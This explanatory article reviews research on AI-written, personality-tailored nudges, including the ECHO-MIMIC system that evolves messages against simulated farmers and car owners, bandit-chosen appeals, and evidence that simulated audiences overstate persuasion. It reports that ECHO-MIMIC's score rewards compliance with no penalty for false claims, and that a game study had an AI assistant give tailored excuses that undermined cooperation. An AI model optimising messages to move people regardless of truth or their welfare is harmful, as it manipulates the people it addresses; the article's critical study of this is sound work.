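# AI-written nudges tailored to personality: how they are optimised, what they achieve and when they manipulate

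## Nudges, personality types and the idea of matching them

A nudge is a small change in how someone presents a choice, meant to steer what people do while leaving every option open. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write nudges as short messages tailored to different kinds of people, such as an anxious saver or a sociable one. Developers can also have a program revise the messages repeatedly and keep the versions that score best. Whether tailoring or optimising messages this way influences real people more than one good message for everybody is an empirical question. Researchers were trying to match appeals to personalities for years before language models could write them.

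### What counts as a nudge

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the word "nudge" its technical meaning in *Nudge* (2008). They use "choice architecture" to mean the setting in which people make decisions, such as the order of dishes in a cafeteria or the boxes on a form. A nudge is any part of that setting that predictably changes people's behaviour without ruling out an option or significantly changing their economic incentives. It must also be easy to avoid. Placing fruit at eye level counts as a nudge, but banning junk food doesn't because it removes an option.

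Four kinds of nudge come up often, and the book has an example of each. One is the default, which is what happens if a person does nothing. When the investment firm Vanguard offered employees a scheme that raised their pension contributions every year, 23% signed up. Once employers enrolled new staff automatically and let them opt out, 78% of savers took part.

A social comparison shows people how their behaviour compares with other people's. In San Marcos, California, researchers told households how their energy use compared with the norm. Households that were told only that they used less than the norm began to use more. Those whose message also included a smiling face did not show this increase.

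A commitment has people bind themselves in advance. Under a plan named Save More Tomorrow, employees agreed to put part of each future pay rise into their pension. At the first firm to try it, those who joined went from saving about 3.5% of their income to 13.6% in three and a half years. (They had chosen to join, so the plan may not deserve all the credit.)

Framing changes how facts are described without changing the facts. Patients and doctors both view an operation more favourably when they hear that 90 of 100 patients are alive five years later than when they hear that 10 are dead.

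Sunstein (2014), in *Nudging*, separates nudges from two other policy tools, namely orders, which include mandates and bans, and economic incentives such as subsidies, fees and taxes. A message that offers a farmer a subsidy is therefore an incentive, even if its designers call it an "economic nudge". Nudges are harder to separate from arguments. An argument gives people reasons to assess, whereas a default works on people who never think about it. But Sunstein's list of ten important nudges also includes warnings, reminders and the disclosure of information, and a written message can easily be both a nudge and an argument. For example, "Most of your neighbours have insulated their lofts" is a social comparison and also some evidence that insulation is worth having. Sunstein adds that nudges should be open and should never amount to manipulation, though the definition of manipulation is disputed.

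Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to leave choosers better off, as judged by the choosers themselves. Their definition doesn't require this, however, and many nudges now benefit other people. In an interview published by the World Economic Forum (2021), Sunstein gave the example of Swiss schemes that enrol people in clean energy by default. Customers can opt out, and the purpose is to cut emissions, which benefits everyone else at least as much as the customer.

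### Traits, types and personas

The best-known description of personality, the Big Five, has five scales: openness (curiosity, a taste for novelty), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion, agreeableness, and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel bad). Scores usually come from a questionnaire in which people rate how well statements such as "I get stressed easily" describe them. Their answers to several statements add up to a score on each scale, and the set of scores is a personality profile.

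A program can also estimate the scores without asking, from the pages a person has liked online or the words they write. *Personalizing persuasive technologies* (2015) calls asking "explicit" and estimating "implicit". The implicit method is convenient for the sender because the recipient doesn't have to cooperate or even know about it. It also adds a second source of error, because the program is estimating a questionnaire score that is itself an approximation.

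Personality traits vary by degree, so a researcher who sorts people into types, such as "extraverts", has to choose a cut-off score. Because most people score somewhere near the middle, the cut-off will put many people who are nearly alike on opposite sides.

A persona is even further from measurement. It is a short description of a kind of person, such as a farmer who cares mainly about profit, and need not describe anyone real. A developer gives it to a language model as an instruction, either to write for that kind of person or to answer as one. A nudge that suits the persona will suit real farmers only to the extent that they resemble it, which needs to be checked.

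### The matching hypothesis

Tailoring means writing or choosing a message to fit what the sender knows about its recipient. The case for it is that an appeal should work better when it fits the recipient's traits, motives or way of making decisions, an idea researchers call matching. In *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Lukin, Anand and colleagues tested one version of this idea, that emotional arguments suit some personalities and factual arguments suit others.

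People respond differently to the same nudge. *Nudge me right* (Peer, Egelman and colleagues, 2020) cites two cases from earlier work. Letters telling late taxpayers that most of their neighbours had paid worked on most recipients but backfired among the 5% with the largest debts. A comparison of household electricity use influenced liberal households but had no effect on conservative ones.

Matching nudges to personality can help only if people with different personalities respond differently, but such differences aren't enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a social comparison raises compliance by 10 percentage points among extraverts and 4 among introverts, while a factual message raises it by 3 and 2. The social comparison is the better message for both groups, so a sender gains nothing by knowing each person's personality score. Suppose instead that the factual message raises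 compliance by 7 points among introverts. If the two groups are the same size, sending each its better message raises compliance by 8.5 points on average, compared with 7 for sending everyone the social comparison.

The size of the benefit also depends on what matching is compared with. In that example, matching gains 8.5 points over sending nothing, 2.5 over picking a message at random, and 1.5 over the best generic message (the best single message written for everyone). A sender who already knows which message works best overall therefore gains only 1.5 points from knowing people's personalities. Many reported gains from tailoring are measured against sending nothing or a random message.

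A sender can tailor the content of a nudge, such as its wording, its examples or the recipient's name, or the kind of nudge, so that one person gets a social comparison and another a reminder. Peer and colleagues draw this distinction and study only the choice among kinds. A sender can also vary the behaviour asked for. Peer and colleagues give the example of a tax form that invites people to save part of their refund, with a suggested amount that could depend on the income declared on the same form. Tailoring the request makes nudges harder to compare, because more people will comply with an easier request whatever the wording.

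### Matching before language models

The psychologist Robert Cialdini grouped persuasion tactics into six principles. People tend to return favours (reciprocity), to want what is running out (scarcity), to defer to experts (authority), to act in line with what they have said or done (commitment), to do as others do (consensus) and to agree with people they like (liking). *Must Read*, a survey of computational persuasion (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), still lists the six among the theories that computer scientists draw on.

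Kaptein and Eckles (2012), in *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion*, repeatedly exposed people to persuasive appeals to estimate the effect on each individual. The estimated effect was negative for many participants. An appeal to authority, for example, raised compliance on average but could lower it for up to 35% of people.

The obvious response is to record which appeals have worked on each person. This record is called a persuasion profile, and it requires no theory of personality. Kaptein's *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting* reports higher revenue from a shopping system that built such profiles during use than from one that did not. Kaptein and van Halteren's *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention* (2012) gives the fullest account of how the method works and tests it on 1,129 users of a commercial fitness service.

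The users wore a small activity monitor and had to plug it into a computer to upload their data. Anyone who didn't upload for three days got an email reminder, and another after six. The researchers wrote short paragraphs to insert in the reminder, two each for scarcity, authority and consensus. A reminder counted as a success if the user uploaded data within 24 hours of opening it.

For each user and each appeal, the program kept an estimate of the chance of success. It started with a guess, μ, that counted as much as M past reminders. After k successes in n reminders, the estimate became (k + Mμ) / (n + M). The starting guess for authority was 0.52, with a weight of about one and a half reminders, so one ignored email would lower the estimate to roughly 0.31 and one success would raise it to 0.71. To choose an appeal, the program drew a random value from the plausible range for each one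 and sent the one with the highest draw, so an appeal with little history could be sent even if its estimate was not the highest.

Kaptein and van Halteren randomly assigned users to four groups. One group received the adaptive messages, one the standard reminder with no added appeal, one the authority message (which had scored best in a pretest with 80 people), and one an appeal picked at random each time.

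| Group | Reminders that succeeded | Users who dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reminder | 28.5% | 25.1% |
| Best pretested message | 24.2% | 26.0% |
| Random appeal | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Adaptive | 26.3% | 18.9% |

The plain reminder had the highest raw success rate, and the overall differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The evidence for the adaptive system comes from repeated use. Every kind of reminder became less effective with repetition, but the adaptive ones declined more slowly than the standard reminder (p = .017) or the pretested one (p = .006). They did not clearly do better than randomly chosen reminders (p = .13), so the benefit may have come from variety rather than from anything the program learned about users. The program also had little data to learn from, because users received an average of about nine reminders each, spread over four kinds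 of message.

Peer and colleagues instead measured people first and then chose the nudge, in a study of passwords. They reasoned that traits related to decision-making should be more useful for changing a decision than general personality, so they did not use the Big Five. They measured decision style (whether someone tends to be rational, intuitive, spontaneous, avoidant or dependent on advice), enjoyment of hard thinking, concern for future consequences, and skill with numbers.

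In the first of two online experiments, 2,074 Americans role-played changing an email password. The system told everyone that their first attempt was too weak. Most then saw one of five nudges, including a strength meter, an estimate of how long a hacker would need to crack the password, and a comparison with other users' passwords. Several traits changed how well the nudges worked. The meter helped only people who thought little about future consequences or who relied heavily on others' advice. This stage was exploratory, and it tested so many pairings of trait and nudge that some effects were bound to appear by chance.

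The second experiment tested personalised nudges on 931 new people. The researchers used the patterns from the first experiment to predict whether the meter or the cracking time would work better for each participant. One group got the predicted nudge, another got one of the two at random, and a control group was told only that their passwords were weak. An attacker with ten rented servers would need about 6.7 days to crack the median password in the control group, 18.5 days in the random group and 74 days in the personalised group.

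That fourfold gain is over nudges chosen at random. Peer and colleagues also made a more demanding comparison, with people who had all received the cracking time, the nudge their predictions favoured for 85% of people. The personalised group still did better (p = .02). But the two groups should have seen different nudges in only about 15% of cases, so the effect on those few people would have to be enormous to shift the average that far. The comparison group also did surprisingly badly, with a median password hardly stronger than the control group's. Chance probably explains part of the gap, and only a larger replication could show how much. Still, predicting on one sample and testing on another is the right design, and few studies of tailoring use it.

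A University of Leeds study, *Does personality matter* (2024), comes closer to current practice because it drew its personality profiles from text. The researchers asked 123 medical students and 34 healthcare professionals to write at least 500 words answering open questions, such as why they had chosen their degree or profession. A commercial program from the company Scaled Insights turned the answers into 113 scores per person, including scores for the Big Five, values and needs. Participants then looked at online courses, one with no nudge and the others each with one of five nudges: feedback on progress, a supporting fact, endorsements from professional bodies, a reward of "kudos" points, or a button to save the course for later. They rated how likely they were to open each course.

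An algorithm sorted the participants into two clusters, which the researchers named "Disciplined" and "Emotional". In the Disciplined cluster, personality scores predicted the ratings better than age, interest or use of technology did. The statistical model fitted the Emotional cluster less well. There are reasons to be cautious about both results. A model with many predictors will fit a small sample well even if most of them are irrelevant. The clusters also differed in age, with 60% of the Emotional cluster between 17 and 22. The ratings were stated intentions, not clicks. Three of the researchers worked for Scaled Insights. Above all, nobody received a nudge chosen to fit their profile, so the study cannot show that matching works.

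Some of the participants' comments are more informative than the models, and a designer could act on them without knowing anyone's personality. Two-thirds of the students mentioned the endorsements as a reason to open the course, compared with 3 of the 34 professionals. Another 3 professionals complained about the endorsements. Everyone who mentioned the kudos points disliked them.

### What language models changed

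People wrote the messages in all of this work, so there were few to choose from. Five researchers brainstormed the fitness reminders and produced six paragraphs. Peer and colleagues matched each person to one of two nudges. Covering twenty personality profiles, five kinds of nudge and ten target behaviours would take a thousand messages, more than any research team would write by hand.

Content was the hardest thing to tailor by hand, but language models have made it the easiest, because they can produce a thousand short messages in minutes for very little money. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a move from selecting among human-written messages to generating tailored ones, at a cost that does not rise in proportion to the audience.

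Finding out which of the thousand messages works has not become easier in the same way. Kaptein and van Halteren needed six months and more than a thousand users to compare four ways of sending a reminder, and the most interesting comparison was still inconclusive. Some developers now use language models to simulate the audience as well as to write the messages.

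## ECHO-MIMIC: evolving nudges for simulated farmers and car owners

ECHO-MIMIC is a research system that writes nudges and improves them automatically. One language model writes a message and another plays the person who receives it. A program then keeps and reworks the messages that bring this simulated person's choices closest to a planner's target. *Structuring Collective Action with LLM-Guided Evolution* (Dsouza, Watt and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on simulated farmers deciding how much land to give to wildlife and simulated electric-car owners deciding when to charge, with no real participants in either test.

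The farmers and car owners both face collective action problems, in which the choice that suits each person does not suit the group. A farmer who leaves a strip of land wild loses some crops, and the strip does little for wildlife if it isn't connected to other habitat. A connected network across several farms does much more, but each farmer would rather the neighbours provided the land for it.

### Evolutionary search

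An evolutionary search starts with a set of candidates, called a population, and gives each one a score, called its fitness. It makes new candidates by altering or combining existing ones, scores them, keeps the best and repeats, with each round called a generation. The search needs a way to score candidates but no theory of why they work.

Older evolutionary methods altered candidates at random. Random changes suit lists of numbers but ruin most sentences and programs. A language model can alter a sentence and keep it readable. *ReVEL* (2026) credits FunSearch, a 2023 system, with pioneering the combination of language models and evolutionary selection. A later system, AlphaEvolve, has found new mathematical constructions this way, as Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets note in *ImprovEvolve*.

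Persuasion is harder to score than mathematics, where a computer can often score a candidate solution exactly. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes a search that evolved debating strategies over 20 generations and ranked them in tournaments using Elo ratings, as in chess. The debates concerned questions with right answers, so the researchers could check whether the more persuasive strategies were also more accurate. For a small model, the correlation between rating and accuracy was 0.89. The equivalent check for a nudge is whether it changes what real people do, which Dsouza and colleagues have not yet tested.

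### Four stages, from profit to habitat

The researchers generated an imaginary landscape of five neighbouring farms with nine plots each, using crop types and yields from a 2022 Canadian inventory. For each plot, the farmer decides how much of the margin to manage for wildlife, how much of the plot to convert to habitat, and where to put both.

Stage 1 establishes what the farmers currently do. With real farmers, this would mean observing them. In the simulation, an existing economic model calculated the choices that maximise each farm's net present value, which is its total future profit with later years counting for less.

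In Stage 2, a language model writes short Python programs that take facts about a plot, such as its crop, yield and price, and return the farmer's decision. The evolutionary search improves these programs until their decisions match those from Stage 1. If a program crashes, another model tries to repair it, and a program that stays broken gets a low score. The resulting rules are readable and represent the farmer's habits, which a message can later change.

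Stage 3 evolves a different set of rules for making the choices that would best connect habitat across the whole landscape. Each program still uses only information a farmer would have when deciding. It chooses which sides of a plot to place habitat on, and its error depends on how much its choice overlaps with the ideal one. If the ideal sides are north and east and the program picks only north, it has one of the two sides right, so its error for that decision is 0.5.

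Stage 4 evolves messages meant to move each farmer from the Stage 2 rules towards the collective goal. ECHO refers to the code in Stages 2 and 3, and MIMIC refers to the messages.

The car problem is set up the same way. Five owners each divide their charging among four time slots a day for a week. They want cheap electricity and their preferred hours, while the planner wants lower carbon emissions and no overload on the grid. One of the evolved programs calculates how much spare capacity the grid has in a slot, holds back a small safety margin and fits as much charging as it can into the rest.

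### How a message evolves

In Stage 4, a Policy model writes a message to one farmer. An Agent model, told to act as that farmer, receives the message and the farmer's current decision code. It can edit the code or leave it unchanged, which counts as refusing. The program then runs the code and compares the resulting decisions with the target. This is a better test than asking a simulated farmer to rate the message, because a model could rate a message highly and still leave its code unchanged.

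The search produces new messages in five ways, each of them an instruction to a language model:

- Mutation makes a small change to one message and keeps its structure.
- Crossover combines the useful parts of two messages.
- The first kind of exploration takes two messages and asks for one as different from them as possible.
- The second kind of exploration finds what two messages have in common and builds a new message on that, with something added.
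- Reflection shows the model the top few messages, for example five, with their scores, and asks for one that will score higher.

Parents and offspring go into one pool. The best candidates survive automatically, and the rest compete on score for the remaining places, which keeps the population the same size. The same five operations produce the decision code. When Dsouza and colleagues traced the ancestry of their best code, crossover appeared most often and accounted for the largest share of the improvement. Reflection appeared rarely and added little directly. This analysis covered code, and messages may evolve differently.

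The farm tests used three personas. The Resistant farmer is sceptical of new methods and attached to traditional practices, the Economic farmer cares mainly about profit and return on investment, and the Social farmer is influenced by neighbours and community norms. The Policy model had instructions to write one of two kinds of nudge. A Behavioural nudge uses social proof (evidence that others are already doing something), commitment and framing, without significant new money. An Economic nudge, strictly speaking an incentive, offers a package of payments within a budget.

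According to Dsouza and colleagues, the best Behavioural messages relied on social proof and low-risk trials. To invent an example, a message might tell a farmer that three nearby farms have planted wild margins and suggest trying it on one field for a season. The best Economic messages offered subsidies or premium prices in return for clear commitments. The car owners had more varied personas. One was a battery engineer with solar panels and a budget to balance. For this group, the Policy model had no instructions on which kind of appeal to use, and over the generations its messages came to use personal benefits, social proof and environmental impact.

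### What the score rewards

For each plot, the program compares two target amounts with the two amounts that the farmer's edited code produces. It takes the size of each gap, adds the two and averages over all the plots on the farm:

Error = average over plots of ( |M/4 − m| + |H/4 − h| )

M is the number of directions, out of four, in which the ideal plan places a margin intervention on that plot, and m is the fraction of the margin the farmer treats. H and h are the corresponding quantities for habitat conversion. Fitness is one divided by the error, with a tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero.

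For example, an ideal plan might put margins on two sides of a plot and habitat on one, so the targets are 0.5 and 0.25. Before the nudge, the farmer treats 0.1 of the margin and converts nothing to habitat, so the error is 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65. After the nudge, the farmer treats 0.4 and converts 0.2, so the error falls to 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15 and fitness rises from about 1.5 to about 6.7. Dsouza and colleagues report their results as accuracy, which is one minus the error, and the plot's accuracy rises from 0.35 to 0.85.

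The formula rewards compliance with the planner's target and has no term for the farmer's welfare. The farmers start from the choices that maximise their modelled profit, so any change can only lower that profit or leave it the same, unless a subsidy makes up the difference. Farmers might still gain overall if everyone took part, as sometimes happens when people solve a collective action problem, but the score does not measure this.

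The score also leaves out other things a planner would care about. It has no penalty for false statements, so an untrue claim about the neighbours scores as well as a true one if the simulated farmer acts on it. It doesn't include the cost of subsidies, which appears only as a budget in the Policy model's instructions, or the location of the habitat. A farmer who treats half the margin but on the wrong two sides gets a perfect score, although the purpose is to connect habitats. Because the formula penalises any departure from the plan, a farmer who does more for wildlife than the plan requires scores worse than one who does exactly enough.

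### What the simulations found

Dsouza and colleagues ran the system with five models from Google and OpenAI, including Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and GPT-5 mini. They compared it with DSPy MIPROv2, which automatically improves the instructions and examples given to a language model, and AutoGen, which has several language-model agents work on a task together. Each range in the table runs from the worst model's result to the best model's.

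| Accuracy | DSPy | AutoGen | ECHO-MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farms: reproducing current behaviour | 0.41–0.55 | 0.40–0.52 | 0.93–0.95 |
| Farms: code for the collective goal | 0.00–0.18 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.24–0.35 |
| Farms: messages | 0.33–0.43 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Cars: reproducing current behaviour | 0.51–0.62 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.95–0.97 |
| Cars: code for the collective goal | 0.66–0.71 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.85–0.93 |
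| Cars: messages | 0.70–0.76 | 0.78–0.83 | 0.91–0.94 |

ECHO-MIMIC did best in every comparison. An accuracy of 0.82 means that the two gaps on a typical plot added up to 0.18, not that 82% of farmers complied. The table has no row for simulated people who received no message, so it doesn't show how much the messages changed behaviour.

The weakest result is the code for the collective goal on farms, at 0.24 to 0.35. Its error measure is harsher than the one for messages, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, the system was much better at getting simulated farmers to adopt roughly the right amount of habitat than at working out where to put it.

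Each result averages only five agents and two runs from different random starting points. The caption of the results table lists 25 generations, but the appendix lists a maximum of 25 for the code and 10 for the messages. With a population of 25, it is unclear whether the search scored roughly 600 messages or 250. Either way, accuracy was measured on the same simulated people the search used to select the messages. The best of hundreds of messages probably scored well partly because of luck or a quirk of the model simulating the farmer, and only a test on new recipients could show how much.

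Dsouza and colleagues compared personas on the farms that were hardest for the search. Social farmers given Behavioural nudges and Economic farmers given Economic nudges did best. Behavioural nudges also moved Economic farmers' decisions closer to the target, after an initial lag.

The instructions probably explain much of this pattern. The researchers told one model that it was a farmer who follows the neighbours and told another to write about what the neighbours were doing, so it is unsurprising that the first responded to the second's messages. They report no comparison with a generic message evolved for all three personas together, so the benefit of tailoring remains unmeasured.

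The researchers also say little about the Resistant farmer. Their discussion of the results names no nudge that worked well or badly for this persona, which is also missing from their list of the best pairs. An appendix traces how the best Behavioural message for a Resistant farmer evolved, and the sample messages include one of each kind for this persona. The researchers don't distinguish a farmer who refuses for a good reason, such as knowing that a field floods, from one who refuses out of habit. The score counts both refusals as error for the next generation to reduce, but that doesn't settle whether overcoming them would be manipulation.

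### The same appeals with real people

Social proof has a mixed record among real farmers in the trials that Baaken, Thomas and colleagues (2025) review in *Advancing Agri-Environmental Policy with Behavioral and Experimental Economics*. Telling farmers what their peers were doing did not make a standard reminder letter about a large American conservation programme more effective. Adding a social comparison to a letter inviting forest owners to join a bird-habitat scheme made the letter less effective. But irrigators in Colorado and Kansas who received an annual comparison with their peers used about 4% less groundwater.

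The closest field test of the messages that ECHO-MIMIC favoured took place in Sweden. *Nudging fails to increase conservation actions among farmers* reports on more than 7,200 farmers, some of whom received a postcard with the photograph and testimonial of another farmer who had found conservation practices easy and worthwhile. The others received the farming board's standard campaign material. The postcard had no measurable effect on requests for an advisory visit, the first step towards joining a new scheme. An evolved and tailored message might do better than a postcard that was the same for every recipient, but a simulation in which social proof works readily is a poor guide to how farmers like these would respond.

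One of the most effective nudges in Baaken and colleagues' review was a default, which had a strong positive effect in auctions for conservation contracts. A language model can't set a default by writing a message, because somebody has to change the form. The review also reports that farmers are particularly resistant to nudges. A real farmer may have no objection to a new farming method but dislike being steered towards it, whereas the simulated Resistant farmer distrusts new methods themselves.

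An online game provides better evidence that tailored AI messages can change cooperation. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,283 people to play in groups of about five. In each of five rounds, every player received ten tokens and decided how many to put into a common fund against a flood. Players kept their remaining tokens if the fund reached an average of six per player. Otherwise, there was an 80% chance that everyone lost that round's tokens. The tokens were worth up to $2.50 per player over the game.

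Some groups played without a message or an assistant. In others, players made a first choice, then either read a fixed message or chatted with an AI assistant for at least 30 seconds, and could then revise their choice. One version of the assistant was also given the result of a questionnaire about how each player liked to divide resources with others. It appealed to duty and collective care with cooperative players and to personal gain with individualistic ones, much as MIMIC does with its Social and Economic farmers.

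The assistant raised contributions and the share of groups that reached the target. In the first round, the tailored version had the largest effect, followed by the untailored version and then the fixed message. The effects faded after the first few rounds, even though players kept talking to the assistant in every round. Møller and colleagues then had the assistant give players excuses to contribute less. This harmed cooperation more than the original assistant had helped it, and the harm lasted longer, especially when the assistant tailored its excuses.

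The exact sizes of these effects are less certain than the test results indicate, because the researchers assigned whole groups to each condition but tested contributions player by player, and players in the same group influence one another. With about 50 groups per condition, the gap between the tailored and untailored versions is the least certain. The difference between the two directions of persuasion is more worrying for a system like ECHO-MIMIC. Its search would work just as well with a target that harmed the group, because the target is just a set of numbers in the formula.

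### Warnings and proposed safeguards

Dsouza and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They describe the personas and the edited code as proxies that need validation with real participants, and they say any deployment should wait for preregistered experiments, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data. They warn that messages will become outdated as prices, ecology and policy change. They list manipulation, unequally shared burdens and harm to smallholders as risks of the persuasive part. They also mention Goodhart risks, where a measure stops tracking what people care about once a system optimises for it.

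ECHO-MIMIC proposes many safeguards. People would approve high-impact changes, the system would send a limited number of messages, and teams would keep audit logs and deliberately try to make the models produce harmful output. Personality profiles would be opt-in and use as little data as possible. Operators would cap payouts, track whether some types of farmer lose more than others and add fairness to the objective. Panels of the people affected would help decide which trade-offs are acceptable. Only adding fairness to the objective would change what the search optimises for. The rest would catch bad messages after the search had produced them, and none would add the individual farmer's welfare to the score.

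The plan for real use may also conflict with the safeguards. The system would profile farmers as resistant, cost-focused or socially influenced, and could infer these types from records of their behaviour. Such profiling can be opt-in only if farmers know about the inference. The plan then treats each round of real messages as a new generation, with the farmers' responses replacing the simulated ones. This would correct the simulation's errors, but slowly, because a real farmer decides what to plant only once or twice a year, while a simulated one can respond to 250 messages in an afternoon.

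### Learning which values to appeal to

A bandit algorithm can also optimise messages. It learns by trial which options on a fixed list work best, as Kaptein and van Halteren's program did with fitness reminders. A contextual bandit keeps separate records for different kinds of people, so it can learn that one appeal suits older men and another younger women.

*Leveraging Language Models and Bandit Algorithms to Drive Adoption of Battery-Electric Vehicles* (Namikoshi, Shamma and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, built at the Toyota Research Institute. Its appeals could draw on eight values or concerns: American-made products, battery life, carbon emissions, charging infrastructure, economic benefits, ethical consumption, government incentives and status. The bandit sorted people into four groups, by gender and by whether they were under 45, and chose two of the eight values for each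 person. GPT-4 then wrote one sentence appealing to those values.

GPT-4 also simulated the audience. The researchers gave it a persona with a name, age, income, education, political party and other details, mostly drawn from US census figures, and asked it to rate its preference for electric cars from 0 to 100 before and after reading the sentence. The change in the rating was the bandit's reward.

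To choose a pair of values, the bandit added each pair's average reward so far in that group to a bonus for rarely tried pairs. The bonus was √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of steps so far and n is the number of times the bandit had tried that pair in that group. It keeps the bandit from settling too early on a pair that was merely lucky.

Across 1,000 simulated participants, the average rating rose by 3.39 points when the bandit chose the values, 3.62 when the program chose them at random, and 3.04 when GPT-4 wrote its sentence without any chosen values. So the bandit did no better than random choice. Namikoshi and colleagues conclude that supplying values works better than just asking GPT-4 to persuade, but the evidence for this is also weak. Individual changes had a standard deviation of more than 11 points, so gaps of about half a point between groups of 1,000 can easily arise by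 chance.

The researchers suggest that the bandit needed a longer run or more information about each person. The arithmetic supports the first explanation. Eight values make 28 pairs, which gives 112 combinations across four groups, so each combination got about nine tries. The researchers had also rescaled the rewards to run from 0 to 1, which turned a five-point advantage into 0.025, while the bonus for uncertainty is still about 1.2 after nine tries. The algorithm would therefore spend almost the whole run trying every pair in turn, and its choices would be hard to tell from random ones.

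A later study with real people also found little use for a bandit once a language model was writing the messages. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026) sent daily messages about physical activity to 54 people, mostly young adults at universities, for up to four weeks. Each day the participants described their situation in their own words, received a reply produced by one of five methods picked at random, and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 5. Fixed templates averaged 2.62 when the program chose them at random and 2.76 when a bandit chose them. Messages written by a language model averaged 3.79, whether the model or a bandit chose the technique (such as stressing the benefits of exercise or comparing the person with others). Giving the model the person's earlier messages and ratings raised the average to 3.89, which was not a significant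 improvement.

In interviews, participants valued replies that took account of what they had written that day. One had described the death of a close relative and received a generic reply. This kind of tailoring uses what a person has just written and needs no personality profile or demographic group. However, people can rate a message as helpful without exercising more. Hofer and colleagues also found that the bandit had an advantage in variety, which some participants liked. It kept using all four techniques, while the language model on its own stressed the benefits of exercise in 60 to 70% of its messages.

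Namikoshi and colleagues compared their simulated participants with real people, which the ECHO-MIMIC tests did not do. They showed GPT-4's simulated participants a set of fixed messages about electric cars that an earlier survey had shown to about 4,000 real people. The correlation between the messages' average effects on the two audiences was only 0.22, so a message that worked well on GPT-4 was only slightly more likely than any other to work well on people. The simulated participants also liked electric cars more to begin with. Real people's starting ratings went down to 0, but none of the 1,000 simulated participants started below 20. An algorithm that learns from such an audience gets no information about the people most opposed to electric cars.

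## Whether simulated audiences respond as people do

Namikoshi and colleagues checked their simulated car buyers against an earlier survey of real people, and the match was poor. Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes made a more direct comparison at the MIT Media Lab in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025). They tested the same chatbots and texts on real people, on language models imitating those people, and on language models playing invented characters.

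### The same persuasion for people and their copies

The researchers surveyed about 1,200 American adults on climate change and their use of plastic, before and after trying to persuade them to live more sustainably. Some participants read a fixed text. Others talked for five rounds with a chatbot that made its case without asking about them. A third group had a personalised chatbot, which first asked about details such as age, hobbies and location, then about what kept the person from living more sustainably, and tailored its arguments to the answers.

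Each format came in four versions, one for each persuasion strategy:

- Future-self continuity asks people to picture their own later lives, so that distant consequences feel closer.
- Moral foundations appeals to right and wrong and to social norms.
- Action-oriented messaging gives concrete steps to take.
- Freestyle leaves the approach to the language model.

To make the copies, the researchers gave a language model the traits and background that each real participant had reported. The invented personas had randomly drawn names, jobs, hobbies and views on climate. The abstract reports 3,200 participants, but its three groups of 1,200 add up to 3,600. After excluding people who failed an attention check, rushed or gave incomplete answers, the researchers analysed 1,129 people, 1,129 copies and 1,200 invented personas, or 3,458 in all.

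The table shows average changes for four of the nine outcomes, converted to points out of 100.

| Outcome | Real people | Copies of those people | Invented personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policy | +1.4 | +5.0 | +10.1 |
| Pro-environmental intentions | +0.7 | +10.7 | +18.7 |
| Sustainable consumption | +1.7 | +13.9 | +24.6 |
| Self-reported plastic use | +0.1 | −20.9 | −16.6 |

Doudkin and colleagues use the term "synthetic persuasion paradox" for their finding that the models easily persuaded other models but hardly persuaded people. Basing the simulation on real participants usually reduced the exaggeration, but much of it remained. These simulations overstated the change in policy support by a factor of about 3.5 and the change in intentions by a factor of more than 15, so a planner could not correct the results by dividing them all by the same number. The last row of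 the table covers past plastic use, which a short chat can't change. People's answers stayed the same, but the simulated participants reported using much less, which the researchers attribute to a bias towards socially desirable answers.

Among real people, only two effects were statistically significant. Future-self messages from the personalised chatbot slightly raised intentions (p = .04), and the untailored chatbot slightly raised sustainable consumption (p = .034). With nine outcomes and about five comparisons on each, chance alone would produce roughly two such results.

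A simulator that tripled every effect would still rank the messages correctly, so exaggeration need not prevent a search from finding the best one. But the MIT results give little reason to think the ranking was correct. Doudkin and colleagues compared how much each strategy moved people with how much it moved the simulated participants. For self-reported plastic use, the correlation was −0.97, which would mean the simulation ranked the strategies almost exactly backwards, but this figure is mostly noise because it rests on four strategies that hardly differed in their effect on people.

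The researchers had chosen the four strategies in a pretest on 15,000 simulated participants. They compared seven strategies and dropped three, including social norms and scientific information. This was one round of the kind of selection that an evolutionary search repeats, and the strategies it selected had almost no effect on people. The researchers did not test the three dropped strategies on people, so it is unclear whether any of them would have worked better.

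### Errors in both directions

Other simulations of persuasion show the same exaggeration. In *Green Bots versus Red Bots*, Muntean, Al Ali and colleagues gave language models Big Five personalities and ran 1,080 dialogues between them. The models' beliefs shifted more than people's do. The simulated partisans also varied less within each political group than real ones do and reproduced ideological stereotypes.

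Simulated participants can also fail to respond when people would. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reran 12 well-known human experiments on 10 models. Where the original experiment had found an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Of the simulated effects that went in the same direction as the human ones, 54% were less than half or more than twice as large, and overestimates were more common than underestimates.

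One of the 12 experiments tested framing, a standard kind of nudge. People tend to choose a guaranteed outcome when the wording stresses gains and a gamble when it stresses losses. The models often chose the guaranteed outcome under both wordings. Such a simulated audience would be little help in finding well-framed messages, because wording that matters to people would barely affect a message's score.

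Liu and colleagues found that adding demographic details to the personas slightly improved agreement with the human results. Adding a life story made no difference on average, because it improved agreement on some effects and worsened it on others.

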